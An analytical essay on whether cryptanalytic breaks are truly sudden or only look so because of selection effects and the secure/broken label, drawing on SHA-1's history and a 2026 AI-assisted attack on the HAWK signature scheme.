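# Selection effects that make cryptanalytic progress look discontinuous

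## What counts as a break, and what counts as a discontinuity?

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat encryption, digital signatures and other techniques that protect data. In popular accounts of its history, a cipher holds for years and then suddenly collapses when somebody publishes a paper. Some of that suddenness may come from how people choose and label the cases. Engineers put a method into use only while nobody knows a good attack on it, so a method in use has a clean record until somebody finds a flaw. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from how cases got into the record. The labels add to the distortion because people mostly describe a method as either secure or broken, with nothing in between. To judge how much of the suddenness remains after accounting for these effects, we need to define both a break and sudden progress.

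### Schemes, keys and attacks

A scheme is a fully specified method of encrypting, signing or hashing data, with stated key sizes. Hashing reduces a file to a short fingerprint, so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same one. For encryption and signing, users keep only a key secret, which is a string of random bits that the method takes as input. In a symmetric cipher such as AES, a standard since 2001 and now used almost everywhere, the sender and receiver share one key. In a public-key scheme, each user has a public key, which anybody can use to encrypt messages to that user or check the user's signatures, and a private key, which only the user can use to decrypt or sign. An attack is a procedure that gives an outsider something the scheme should prevent them from getting, such as the key or a forged signature.

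Designers publish their schemes and ask strangers to attack them because there is little other evidence of security. All public-key encryption rests on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical operations are easier to do than to undo (AI Frontiers, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*). Without a proof, the evidence for a scheme is a history of failed attacks, and a failed attack is strong evidence only if a skilled person made it with full knowledge of the design. Even this evidence can be thin. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that public-key schemes depend on a handful of conjectured hard problems, and that too few people have worked on even the older ones to rule out better attacks.

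### Attack cost

The attack cost of a scheme is the number of operations the best publicly known attack needs, where one operation is roughly one trial run of the scheme. Cryptographers write this number as a power of two and call the exponent the bits of security.

If a cipher has a 128-bit key and no known weakness, an attacker can still try every key, which takes 2^128 operations, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A million computers, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about 10^16 years. If somebody then found a shortcut that took 2^40 operations, or about 1.1 trillion, just one of those computers could finish in under twenty minutes. The cipher's security would have fallen by 88 bits, from 128 to 40. Each lost bit halves the work, so the attack would be about 3 × 10^26 times easier.

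Designers normally state a security target, which is the amount of work they promise any attack on their scheme will require. When a known attack requires less, cryptographers call this a break, whether or not anyone could run the attack.

Trying every key is a generic attack. It works on any cipher, and the only defence is a longer key. A structural attack exploits a mathematical property of one scheme or family of schemes. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a structural attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Its model Claude Mythos had produced the attack. The attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that is becoming a standard, because Falcon depends on a different hard problem.

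How much work an attack takes at the key sizes people use is a separate question from how that work grows with longer keys. Green explains that the attack on HAWK roughly halves the bits of security, and that the work it takes still grows exponentially. Suppose an attack takes 2^(n/2) steps against an n-bit key. A 128-bit key then gives only 64 bits of security, but a 256-bit key restores the full 128. An attack that takes n^5 steps needs 2^35 against a 128-bit key and only 2^40 against a 256-bit key. Raising that to 2^128 would require keys about 51 million bits long. Cryptographers can therefore repair a scheme after an exponential attack by lengthening its keys, while a polynomial attack such as n^5 usually leaves the scheme unusable. Longer keys can also make a scheme not worth using. HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, and doubling its keys would take most of that away.

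### From proposal to retirement

A scheme starts as a proposal: its designers publish a specification and a target for how much computation an attack should require. Other cryptographers then review it publicly, often in a competition run by a standards body such as the US institute NIST, and look for attacks that need less computation than the target. HAWK was fairly far along in public review when the attack appeared, and Green thinks it is now very unlikely to become a standard.

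Much of the work in review, and for decades afterwards, goes into attacking deliberately weakened versions. A cipher like AES repeats one scrambling step, called a round, 10, 12 or 14 times depending on the length of the key. The full cipher is so hard to attack that researchers work on reduced-round versions, which have fewer repetitions, and see how many rounds they can break. Anthropic published a result of this kind on the same day as the HAWK attack. It reaches 7 rounds of AES with 2^89 operations, a modest constant-factor improvement on work from 2013. The operation count is a useful summary, but it leaves out the need to get 2^105 encryptions of chosen messages from a device that holds the secret key, which no attacker will ever manage.

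Under the deployment filter, a scheme can go into use if it comes through review with no known attack that takes less work than its security target. With luck, users notice when later research reduces the work an attack takes, and they replace the scheme before anybody can run the attack. This is called retirement. Most public-key encryption in use would fall to an attack that a quantum computer could run efficiently, according to AI Frontiers. In something close to a mass retirement, its users are now moving to "post-quantum" replacements without waiting for a machine that can run the attack.

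### Measuring sudden progress in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collected historical cases in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The investigation defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolating the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. A discontinuity of between 10 and 100 years is moderate, one of at least 100 years is large, and both are "substantial". A discontinuity is also "robust" if a researcher judges it a clear departure from a trend that was well established beforehand.

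Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* subtracts the five years that passed, leaving 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a jump that delivers a century of expected progress after a century of standstill does not count as a discontinuity.

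For the 128-bit cipher, the method is very sensitive to what happened before the big result. Suppose a minor attack had brought the cipher down to 124 bits four years after publication, a rate of one bit a year. If the 2^40 attack arrives two years later, it removes 84 bits and is a moderate discontinuity of 82 years. Had the minor attack removed only 2 bits, the rate would have been half a bit a year, and the same final attack would be a large discontinuity of 170 years. With no minor attack at all, the method gives the result no size. The group does not score a point with fewer than two earlier ones, since there is no trend to compare it with, and here the only earlier point is the work needed to try every key on the day of publication. Setting the earlier rate to zero would make any progress infinitely many years early. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development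 of AGI* treats such first steps away from zero as a separate phenomenon, because every metric that starts at zero has one.

Whether an attack counts as a discontinuity also depends on the choice of unit. Measured in raw operations, the minor attack, from 2^128 to 2^124, removed fifteen-sixteenths of the work in four years. If progress continued in a straight line, the remaining sixteenth would take about three months to remove, so no later attack, however devastating, could be a discontinuity. Bits are the more sensible unit, because computing power tends to grow by factors.

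### Why breaks come up in arguments about AI

People have long disagreed over whether AI capabilities will rise gradually or in a leap. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson argued for gradual progress against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The answer affects what to prepare for, because a large enough leap could give one party a decisive advantage over everyone else. One argument for a leap is that intelligence may be conceptually simple, so that a single discovery supplies most of it. AI Impacts find that argument weak, but say they would take it more seriously if very simple innovations tended to cause discontinuities. A cipher broken by one clever idea looks like an example of such an innovation.

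In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) wrote that technological progress almost always proceeds relatively smoothly. Paul Crowley agreed that this was the norm but offered cryptanalysis as an exception, because a problem that the designers believed would take 2^256 work can turn out to take 2^24 or less. He added that this rarely happens to ciphers that have been around for a long time. Grace asked whether the practical time to solve the problem collapses, or whether these are theoretical figures. Crowley's example was Nimbus, a cipher whose designer had claimed that no attack could beat trying all 2^128 keys. The published attack needed 256 chosen messages and 2^10 work.

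That is a fall of 118 bits, and a laptop could carry out the attack. But Nimbus was broken less than a year after publication, as Crowley noted. Unless somebody published a weaker attack in those months, there is only one earlier data point, and so no trend for the break to depart from. Under the AI Impacts rules, it would not be scored.

(Cryptography also appears in these arguments on the side of invention. In the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, one participant names the one-time pad as a plausible discontinuity and another names the first public-key method, of 1976. Those are advances in building schemes, and they are no evidence about how schemes fall.)

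### Status, cost and practice

Grace's question distinguishes three kinds of event that could all be called a "jump". A status jump is a change in a scheme's label from secure to broken. A cost jump is a large fall in attack cost from a single result. A practical jump is a change from an attack that nobody can run to one that somebody can. The fall from 2^128 to 2^40 is all three, which may be why people picture it when they hear that a cipher has been broken. With small changes, the example would show some of these jumps without the others.

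| Event | Status jump | Cost jump | Practical jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target 2^128; attack cost falls from 2^128 to 2^40 | yes | yes, 88 bits | yes |
| Target 2^128; attack cost falls from 2^128 to 2^127 | yes | no, 1 bit | no |
| Target 2^128, but with a 256-bit key; attack cost falls from 2^256 to 2^168 | no | yes, 88 bits | no |
| Target 2^128; a 2^64 attack has been public for years, and somebody now buys enough computers to run it | no | no | yes |

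The last row depends more on money than on mathematics. At a billion operations a second, 2^64 operations take one computer about 585 years and a million computers about five hours. DES, the official US encryption standard from 1977 to 2002, became vulnerable because computers got cheaper. Its keys were 56 bits long, so trying all of them took 2^56 operations in both 1977 and 1997.

The AI Impacts method works well only for the cost column, because it requires a quantity tracked over time rather than a label with two values.

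Real results are as mixed as the invented ones. The HAWK attack is a cost jump, since it removes about half the bits, and a status jump, since that takes the scheme below its target. It isn't a practical jump at the key sizes proposed for real use. But it runs in a few hours against a weakened challenge version that HAWK's designers had released for the purpose, so anybody can check that it recovers keys. Nobody can check the AES result this way, because it would take 2^89 operations, and Green is not sure the claimed speedup would survive once all the details were worked out. The AES result isn't a jump in any of these senses, although "attack on AES" is, as Green says, the phrase that makes people panic. Cryptographers already had attacks on 7 rounds, the gain over them is small, and the full cipher is unaffected.

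## How does using only unbroken schemes make breaks look sudden?

A scheme's security depends on how much computation the best possible attack would need, but cryptographers know this figure only for the best published attack. A scheme can therefore go into use when every published attack is infeasible, even though a practical one exists. A small model shows how this affects the record of breaks.

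### The model

Let K be the work, in bits, that the best published attack on a scheme requires, and let L be the work required by the best attack that exists, whether or not anyone has found it. K falls each time somebody publishes a better attack, but it can't fall below L. Engineers can only see K. They deploy the scheme if K is above the security target T, and in the strictest version of the model they retire it as soon as K reaches T.

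The model also needs a limit, F, on how much computation attackers can afford. Leurent and Peyrin calculated in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* in 2020 that renting enough graphics cards for 2^64 operations cost less than US$100,000. A government could afford more, but 64 bits is a good enough value for F. A practical break happens when K drops to F or lower.

Publishing an attack suddenly changes what the public knows, so K changes but L does not. In *Cryptographic competitions*, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2024) says that when a scheme falls after years or decades of public study, "the algorithm was never secure", and a well-funded attacker could have found the break long before the public did.

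Because nobody can observe L, it is easy to build models that no evidence could refute. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, describes one in which every scheme is breakable and the chance of finding the break approaches certainty as people spend more time looking. Every broken scheme confirms that model, while those still unbroken can be explained by too little time spent looking. The argument here makes no assumption about how many schemes have a low L.

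### How far a scheme in use has to fall

Suppose a scheme is in use and somebody publishes a result that makes breaking it practical. Just before publication, K is above T, because otherwise users would have retired the scheme. Just after, K is at most F. So this one result lowers K by more than T − F bits. With a feasible cost of 64 bits, the drop is more than 48 bits for a target of 112 and more than 64 bits for a target of 128.

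Even if cryptanalysts made nearly all their progress in steps of one or two bits, every practical break of a scheme in use would still be a fall of more than 48 bits, because a smaller fall can't get from one line to the other. People who hear only about practical breaks would not learn of the small steps.

The size of the fall also depends on the target, which engineers choose. If the target is 80 bits, a fall of just over 16 is enough for a practical break. When engineers raise the target to 128, practical breaks should become rarer, and each one requires a larger fall. Somebody comparing the two periods might conclude that cryptanalysis had become more erratic, when only the target had changed. Cheaper computers have the opposite effect because they raise F and narrow the gap. If F reaches K, as it did with DES, a scheme can be broken without any new attack.

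### What retirement does to the mix of cases

Strict retirement is an idealisation, and the effect of relaxing it is easiest to see with numbers. The ones here are invented.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 schemes are in use, each starting at 140 bits of security with a target of 112. Of these, 600 never weaken. Another 300 erode by 4 bits a year as cryptanalysts refine the attacks on them. Each of the last 100 has a flaw that nobody knows about when the scheme goes into use, and when somebody publishes the flaw, the scheme's security drops from 140 bits to 40 at once. So 400 schemes weaken, and 100 of those, or 25%, weaken in a jump.

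An eroding scheme reaches 112 bits after 7 years and would reach 64 after 19, so its users have 12 years to replace it. If they always do, nobody runs an attack on an eroding scheme that is still in use. The only practical breaks on record are then breaks of the 100 flawed schemes, and every one is a jump.

Now suppose that the users of 30 eroding schemes never replace them. After 19 years those schemes are broken in practice too, and jumps make up 100 of 130 practical breaks, or 77%. If public review also finds half of the hidden flaws before the schemes go into use, jumps make up 50 of 80 practical breaks, or 63%.

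| Assumption | Gradual cases | Jumps | Share that are jumps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weakenings, whether or not they lead to a practical break | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Practical breaks if users always retire eroding schemes | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Practical breaks if 30 eroding schemes stay in use | 30 | 100 | 77% |
| The same, and review catches half the hidden flaws | 30 | 50 | 63% |
| The same, and review catches 90% of the hidden flaws | 30 | 10 | 25% |

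Let s be the fraction of eroding schemes that stay in use and m the fraction of hidden flaws that review misses. The share of jumps among practical breaks is then 100m / (100m + 300s), which equals the true share of 25% exactly when m = s, as in the last row. The distortion depends only on the ratio of m to s. Retirement and review push the share in opposite directions, because retirement removes gradual cases and review removes jumps. If m were smaller than s, jumps would look rarer than they are.

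Studying only young schemes has a similar effect, even if no schemes are retired. No eroding scheme gets down to 64 bits in the first 18 years, so all practical breaks in that period are jumps.

A real scheme might both erode and contain a hidden flaw. If all 100 flawed schemes were also eroding, and cryptanalysts found the flaws evenly over 20 years, they would find only 35 during the 7 years of use. They would find the other 65 after everybody had abandoned the schemes. Retirement would then reduce the number of jumps, though with strict retirement the 35 would still be the only practical breaks on record.

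Using only unbroken schemes changes which jumps people see and how many gradual cases they see alongside them, but it cannot create a jump or make one larger. A flawed scheme loses 100 bits of security on the day the attack is published, however many people use it. If the example had no hidden flaws, there would be 30 practical breaks and none would be a jump, however careful users were with the other 270 schemes. A practical break that takes a scheme from 140 bits to 40 in one paper is good evidence that such falls happen, but poor evidence of how often weaknesses take that form.

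### How many flaws get past review?

Bernstein's 2024 paper has a formula for part of this. Let p(M) be the probability that somebody publicly breaks a proposal within M months. Suppose a competition lasts 36 months and then picks a winner at random from the proposals that are still unbroken. The probability that the winner is breakable is

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

The failure rate among proposals that survive review is the number whose flaws review missed divided by the total number of survivors. In Bernstein's illustration, cryptanalysts break 100 of 1,000 proposals in the first 36 months and another 10 by month 180, so at least 10 of the 900 survivors, or about 1.1%, were breakable. He asks why cryptographers worry about a 2^-64 chance that a user picks a weak key but don't obviously worry about this risk.

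In his illustration, review caught at most 100 of 110 breakable proposals, so m is at least 9%. That would be close to the break-even point in the worked example, where 10% of eroding schemes stay in use. The match is weak evidence because both sets of numbers are invented and his p(M) counts any break, including one that lowers a scheme's security by a few bits.

As a real example, Bernstein notes that cryptanalysts publicly broke 5 of the 15 submissions to the AES competition within 12 months, which puts p(12) at about a third, though he adds that a proper estimate would need much more data. Reviewers have also missed flaws. The organisers of eSTREAM, a European competition for ciphers that encrypt data as a continuous stream, selected eight ciphers, and other researchers then found a very efficient attack on one of them, F-FCSR, which needed only 13 megabytes of its output. The competition's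 record had looked perfect on the day of the selection, but Bernstein points out that this is true of any process that excludes schemes with a public break.

A flaw may survive years of review because finding it takes a long chain of ideas, each depending on the last. Bernstein thinks a shortage of people is the simpler explanation. Few experts are able and willing to do public attack work, and they split their time among a huge number of proposals. Competitions attract some of that time, but they also generate proposals that would otherwise not exist. If he is right, K often stays flat because nobody is working on the scheme, and a sudden fall may reflect when someone finally had time to study it.

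### Keys set just above the best attack

Designers deliberately set the target security level far above the amount of work an attacker could feasibly do. The margin between the best known attack and that target can be very small, because a larger one would make the scheme slower.

Serpent, a cipher in the AES competition, repeated its scrambling step for 32 rounds. Bernstein estimates that 12 are enough to make known attacks take 2^128 operations, and the judges dismissed Serpent as too slow. Rijndael, which won and became AES, needs 8 rounds by the same estimate and uses 10 with its shortest key. Bernstein used 20 rounds in his own cipher, Salsa20, though 8 would have reached 128 bits. He writes that he didn't dare use more after what had happened to Serpent, and that a similar design with fewer rounds would have knocked his out of the contest. Contests have also eliminated many submissions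 because their keys were slightly too small or their rounds slightly too few, even where a larger version would have been fast enough to compete. Bernstein concludes that most security margins end up in a narrow range.

When a scheme only narrowly meets its security target, a minor advance is enough to change its label from unbroken to broken. NIST's December 2016 call for submissions to its post-quantum competition required every scheme to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which NIST put at 2^143 elementary logic operations, or gates. Bernstein estimates that the best known attack on one submission, EMBLEM, takes between 2^96 and 2^136 gates. Even the upper estimate is 7 bits below the target, and he classes EMBLEM as broken, although nobody could run an attack of 2^136 gates.

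Kyber, an encryption scheme that NIST went on to standardise, is closer to the line between unbroken and broken. Its designers estimated that attacking the smallest version would take 2^151 gates, 8 bits above the target, and said the estimate might be off by up to 16 bits in either direction. A later improvement to the attacks cut the estimate by almost 10 bits. At face value that leaves a little over 141 bits, slightly under the target. Bernstein doesn't call Kyber broken, because the uncertainty is so wide. NIST has also started to count the work of reading large amounts of memory, which it says adds roughly 20 to 40 bits. So whether Kyber has suffered a status jump depends on a 10-bit advance and a convention for counting memory. If its designers had left a margin of 50 bits, the same advance would have had no effect on the label.

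Thin security margins and the deployment filter both make breaks look sudden, but in different cases. A practical break of a scheme in use requires a large drop in the work needed for an attack. Cryptographers also call a scheme broken when that work falls below the security target, which can take only a tiny drop. Thin margins make these tiny breaks more common.

### Small structural weaknesses

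A stronger version of the selection argument starts from key length, which fixes how much computation the generic attack needs. The computation needed to break a scheme therefore stays the same until somebody finds a structural attack. On this view, any structural weakness must appear as a jump, since a scheme either has a shortcut or it doesn't.

Many structural attacks reduce a scheme's security only a little, so there is no jump in how easy it is to break, even though each attack appears on a particular day. One attack on the encryption scheme FrodoKEM disproved its designers' claim of a large margin, but according to Bernstein it still left the scheme at least as hard to break as AES-128. Another attack takes 2^217 operations against the largest versions of the signature scheme SPHINCS+, which aim for 256 bits. It removes about 40 bits of security but still needs 2^153 times too many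 operations to be practical. The attack on HAWK is more severe, removing about half the bits.

Structural weaknesses vary in severity. Minor ones rarely become well known, because users can keep using the scheme as it is or lengthen its keys.

### SHA-1: fifteen years of erosion

The hash function SHA-1 weakened slowly. NIST published it in 1995, and it was the standard way to fingerprint files for nearly two decades. Digital signature software signs a file's fingerprint instead of the whole file. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one.

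SHA-1 fingerprints are 160 bits long, but SHA-1 started with only 80 bits of security against collisions, because the generic attack takes about 2^80 operations. An attacker who fingerprints 2^80 files has about 2^159 pairs to compare, and each pair matches with probability 2^-160, so at least one match is quite likely.

Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) published the first attack on the full function that beat this figure, taking fewer than 2^69 operations. The attacker starts with two messages that differ in a few chosen bits and tracks how the differences spread through SHA-1's 80 steps, hoping that they cancel out at the end. Earlier researchers had planned these paths with a simplified version of SHA-1's arithmetic, which often led to contradictions in the first 20 steps. Wang and her co-authors dropped the simplification for the first 10 to 15 steps, which let them join almost any starting difference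 to whichever path through the remaining steps needed the least computation. Leurent and Peyrin call this a huge breakthrough, and it lowered SHA-1's collision security by 11 bits.

The next advance came within months. In *New Collision Search for SHA-1*, a set of slides from August 2005, Wang, Yao and Yao explained why the earlier attack took 2^69 operations. It had two stages, and the messages had to satisfy 68 conditions by luck. Each condition holds about half the time, so satisfying all 68 takes about 2^68 tries, and the second stage doubles that. Removing one condition therefore halves the work. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported in *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* that the new attack took 2^63 operations, that there was no paper yet, and that more improvements were likely.

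By 2013 researchers had reduced the work needed for an attack to 2^61, and in 2017 a team computed the first actual collision with a large cluster of graphics cards. Leurent and Peyrin then made the attack about 11 times faster. They measured their figure of 2^61.2 on a graphics card, where the earlier attack takes the equivalent of 2^64.7, so it is an improvement even though it is slightly higher than the 2013 figure. They put the price of a collision at US$11,000.

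| Date | Cost of the best collision attack | Official position on SHA-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 2^80 (generic) | NIST publishes it as a standard |
| 2005 | 2^69, then 2^63 (announced without a paper) | still a standard |
| March 2006 | unchanged | agencies should stop using it for signatures, and must switch by the end of 2010 |
| 2011 | unchanged | NIST deprecates it for new signatures |
| 2013 | 2^61 on ordinary processors, or 2^64.7 on a graphics card | NIST forbids it for signatures from the end of the year |
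| 2017 | first actual collision | unchanged |
| 2020 | 2^61.2 on a graphics card | unchanged |
| December 2022 | unchanged | NIST sets the end of 2030 as the limit for all protective uses |

The work required for an attack fell by about 22 bits in fifteen years, and no single result reduced it by more than 11. The AI Impacts method can't score the first result, because only the generic attack came before it. Going from 80 bits to 69 in ten years gives a rate of 1.1 bits a year. At that rate, the 6-bit reduction in August 2005 equaled about five and a half years of progress and came roughly five years early, well short of the ten years the method requires for a moderate discontinuity. The later reductions were slower than the trend.

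The retirement of SHA-1 began soon after the first attack. NIST (2005) reported that Wang's research had prompted a workshop on hash functions that year. Policy statements collected by NIST (2022) show that the first deadline, set in March 2006, gave agencies until the end of 2010 to switch. The ban on SHA-1 signatures only came at the end of 2013, but this was still more than three years before anyone produced a collision. Judged by official policy, SHA-1 is one of the eroding schemes that users retire in time.

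In practice, many systems were still using SHA-1 in 2020. Leurent and Peyrin found that year that about 17% of servers offering SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, used it to sign the opening exchange of a connection. 18% of top-level internet domains also used it in the signatures that protect their address records. Browsers had begun to reject SHA-1 certificates, but people could still buy them.

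Leurent and Peyrin also attacked software that people were using. They used a harder kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses two different beginnings for the files and then finds endings that make the fingerprints match. The best attack of this kind needed 2^77.1 operations in 2013 and 2^67.1 in 2019, and they reduced this to 2^63.4. They spent US$75,000 renting 900 graphics cards for two months. With these they made two keys for the email encryption program GnuPG that carried different names but had the same SHA-1 fingerprint, so a signature vouching for the first key also vouched for the second. The older branch of GnuPG still used SHA-1 for such signatures by default, and the newer one accepted SHA-1 signatures until the researchers reported the problem.

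This was a practical break of a scheme in use, and it came at the end of a gradual decline, so SHA-1 also belongs with the 30 stragglers of the worked example. Its low starting point contributed, because a scheme that begins at 80 bits is only 16 bits from a feasible attack, and a few modest results can cover that distance before everybody has stopped using it. From 128 bits, a decline to a feasible attack would take more than forty years at SHA-1's average pace.

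MD5, an older hash function, stayed in use in the same way. Researchers announced a break in 2004, and the Flame malware was exploiting MD5 collisions by 2010. Bernstein cites an analysis concluding that Flame's makers used a variant of the attack unknown to the public, and that they may well have developed it before the published version appeared.

Leurent and Peyrin blame the slow withdrawal of SHA-1 on the expense of switching, the difficulty of turning a plain collision into a real attack, and the decade or more it took anyone to compute a collision. NIST cited their results when it set the 2030 limit and plans to publish a revised standard without SHA-1 before then, about 25 years after the first attack.

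## How much of the jump comes from the word "broken"?

A scheme's label changes from "secure" to "broken" only when the work needed to attack it falls below the security target, however gradual the decline. Suppose a scheme with a 128-bit target starts at 140 bits and loses 2 bits a year. Its label stays "secure" for six years, and then a result no bigger than the ones before it changes the label to "broken". The label doesn't change again when the attack becomes practical, about 32 years later at 64 bits.

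In two results that Anthropic published in 2026, the label "broken" didn't match how difficult an attack would be in practice. In July, an attack on the signature scheme HAWK ended its candidacy at NIST within a day, although nobody had recovered a key of the size people would have used. In November, a quantum algorithm changed what theorists believe about the mathematics behind two NIST standards, but it didn't make either standard easier to attack.

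### The symmetry inside HAWK

In May 2026, NIST advanced nine schemes to the third round of its contest for additional signatures, and HAWK was the only lattice-based one, according to The Hacker News (2026). A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. A basis is a set of steps that can be combined to reach every point of the grid, and each grid has many bases. On square graph paper, the obvious basis is one step right and one step up, but the steps (5, 3) and (3, 2) reach the same points.

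HAWK's lattice is a square grid, like graph paper, in many dimensions. The private key is a basis B, a set of steps that can be combined to reach every point on the grid. The public key Q records the lengths of those steps and the angles between them. For the steps (5, 3) and (3, 2), Q would hold the squared lengths, 34 and 13, and the dot product, 21, which fixes the angle. An attacker has to find steps that match Q, and any set that matches can sign messages as well as the original. This is quick in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, has 1,024.

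A basis in 1,024 dimensions has about a million entries when written out in full. HAWK packs it into a 2×2 matrix of polynomials in a symbol ζ, where ζ^n = −1 and each polynomial has n coefficients (512 for HAWK-512). The packing makes the keys compact, but it also gives them symmetries. One symmetry, τ, replaces ζ with −ζ, which flips the sign of every odd power, so 3 + 5ζ − 2ζ² + ζ³ becomes 3 − 5ζ − 2ζ² − ζ³. Applying τ before adding or multiplying polynomials gives the same result as applying it afterward, and applying it twice restores the original.

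Cryptanalysts had been looking at symmetries for some time. In 2024 a team found one that defeated an assumption behind HAWK's original security argument, and the designers amended the assumption. Then van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that an attacker who knew another, less obvious symmetry of the key's lattice could reduce key recovery to a problem on a lattice of at most half the size, which would halve the bits of security. Nobody knew such a symmetry, so the work needed to attack HAWK did not change.

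The attack that supplied one appears in Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. It centres on the matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B), which describes how the sign flip changes the private key. An attacker who doesn't know B can't compute V directly, but can write down equations that V must satisfy. Flipping the signs in V gives τ(B)⁻¹B, which is the inverse of V. V has determinant 1, so inverting it only means swapping two entries and changing the signs of the other two. That makes the equation linear. A second linear equation connects V to Q and τ(Q), which are both public. The attack then has three steps:

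1. The attacker solves the two equations in whole numbers. The solutions form a new lattice with n dimensions, where the original had 2n, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
2. The attacker finds all the shortest vectors. The new lattice is nearly graph paper too, except that some of its directions are longer than the others by a factor of √2. For such lattices the attacker can adapt a 2023 method by Léo Ducas, which only needs to search pieces of n/2 + 1 dimensions.
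3. For HAWK-512 this produces 514 candidates, and a test of which entries are odd leaves only V and −V. V provides the missing symmetry. Van Gent and Pulles's method, with another run of Ducas's, turns it into a working key.

Straznickas and Weis say that, as far as they know, earlier attacks on this family of problems had used only one symmetry of this kind, complex conjugation, which replaces ζ with 1/ζ.

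### What exactly was halved?

Anthropic described the attack on HAWK as "effectively cutting its key strength in half". The dimension of the hardest search fell by about half. Halving the work would have removed only one bit of security, and HAWK lost far more than that.

Most of the work in both the old and new attacks is finding the shortest vector in lattices of some dimension β. A common estimate for one such search is 2^(0.292β) operations, so halving β halves the bits of security. The table uses the paper's figures, and its last column counts gates, which is a less simplified measure.

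| Version | Dimension of largest search | Operations for one search | Gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK-256 | 211 → 129 | 2^62 → 2^38 | 2^74 → 2^52 (one search) |
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^150 → 2^108 (whole attack) |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^274 → 2^150 | 2^288 → 2^182 (whole attack) |

For the whole attack, HAWK-512 loses 42 of its 150 bits (28%) and HAWK-1024 loses 106 of its 288 (37%). These losses are well short of half, partly because 257 is 57% of 452, and the ratio only approaches a half for larger keys. The other main reason is that the paper's estimate includes every search the new attack might need in the worst case, about 2^22 for HAWK-512, while the designers' estimate for the old attack included only 2^9. With a heuristic estimate closer to the designers' method, the new attack takes about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512 and 2^146.5 for HAWK-1024, so the exponents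 are close to half the original bits.

HAWK-512 had a security target of 2^143 gates, the same as AES with a 128-bit key. Its designers estimated that it exceeded that target by only 7 bits, so an attack that removed 8 bits would have changed its label just as this one did by removing at least 42.

HAWK-1024 was meant to be as hard to break as AES with a 256-bit key, and it now falls far short of that. But breaking it still takes 2^146.5 gates, which is enough to meet HAWK-512's target. Whether the same keys count as broken therefore depends on which security level the designers promise. They could have repaired HAWK by using the larger keys for the lower level.

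### How close is the attack to practical?

Straznickas and Weis ran the attack on two keys of HAWK-256, the weakened challenge version. Each took a few hours on one server with 96 processor cores, and the program checked the results by signing messages with them. The paper also gives timings for smaller toy versions on a single core:

| n | Time to recover a key |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.7 seconds |
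| 32 | 1.4 seconds |
| 64 | 19 seconds |
| 128 | 8.6 minutes |

The authors did not attempt HAWK-512. Anthropic said that larger HAWK keys would remain impractical to attack, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026).

A rough calculation for HAWK-512 is less reassuring. NIST estimates that 2^128 trials of AES take 2^143 gates, or 2^15 gates per trial. If one SHA-1 operation takes about as many, then the 2^64 operations that could be rented for under US$100,000 in 2020 take about 2^79 gates. The lower estimate for HAWK-512 is only 2 bits higher. This comparison makes the attack look easier than it is, because the gate counts leave out memory access and other overheads, and large lattice searches need a great deal of memory. Still, a cautious user would not have relied on the 2^108 figure, which is an upper bound on the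 work the attack takes.

So "infeasible" is another yes-or-no label on a continuous cost. Its threshold depends on the attacker's budget and on whether the estimate includes memory.

### Sixty hours of search

HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years, and Anthropic says that Mythos found the better attack in 60 hours of work. Green implies a cost of around US$100,000. Straznickas and Weis say that AI assisted with most of the mathematical discoveries and that they mainly directed, organised and verified the work. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

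Green finds no fundamentally new mathematics in the attack, which extends already well-known tools. That fits Bernstein's view that the best known attacks on a scheme often don't get faster because too few people are working on it. But Ducas and Pulles, who supplied two of the main tools, both helped design HAWK. They were best placed to combine these tools and had strong reasons to look for an attack, but they missed the combination, so a shortage of attackers can't be the whole explanation.

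The size of the fall also depended on the order in which people found things. The construction in the paper works with complex conjugation too, though less well. Everybody was already using that symmetry, so this milder attack could easily have come first. Its lattice has 3n/2 dimensions, and the authors estimate that the largest search is about 72% of its old size. If the same ratio holds for HAWK-512, the milder attack would have cut the search from 452 dimensions to about 325, and the sign flip would then have cut it to 205, on the lower estimate. One search would have gone from 2^132 operations to 2^95 and then to 2^60, in two large falls of 37 and 35 bits instead of one of 72. The first fall alone would have put HAWK-512 below its target.

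### Withdrawn in seventeen hours

A researcher posted the attack on pqc-forum, NIST's public mailing list for post-quantum cryptography, on 28 July 2026. Within about five hours, another cryptographer replied that the result checked out. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next morning, roughly 17 hours after the post. Qtonic Quantum (2026), which gives this timeline, warns against reading the 17 hours as the time it took to evaluate the attack. The team had reviewed the work before publication and is thanked for this in the paper.

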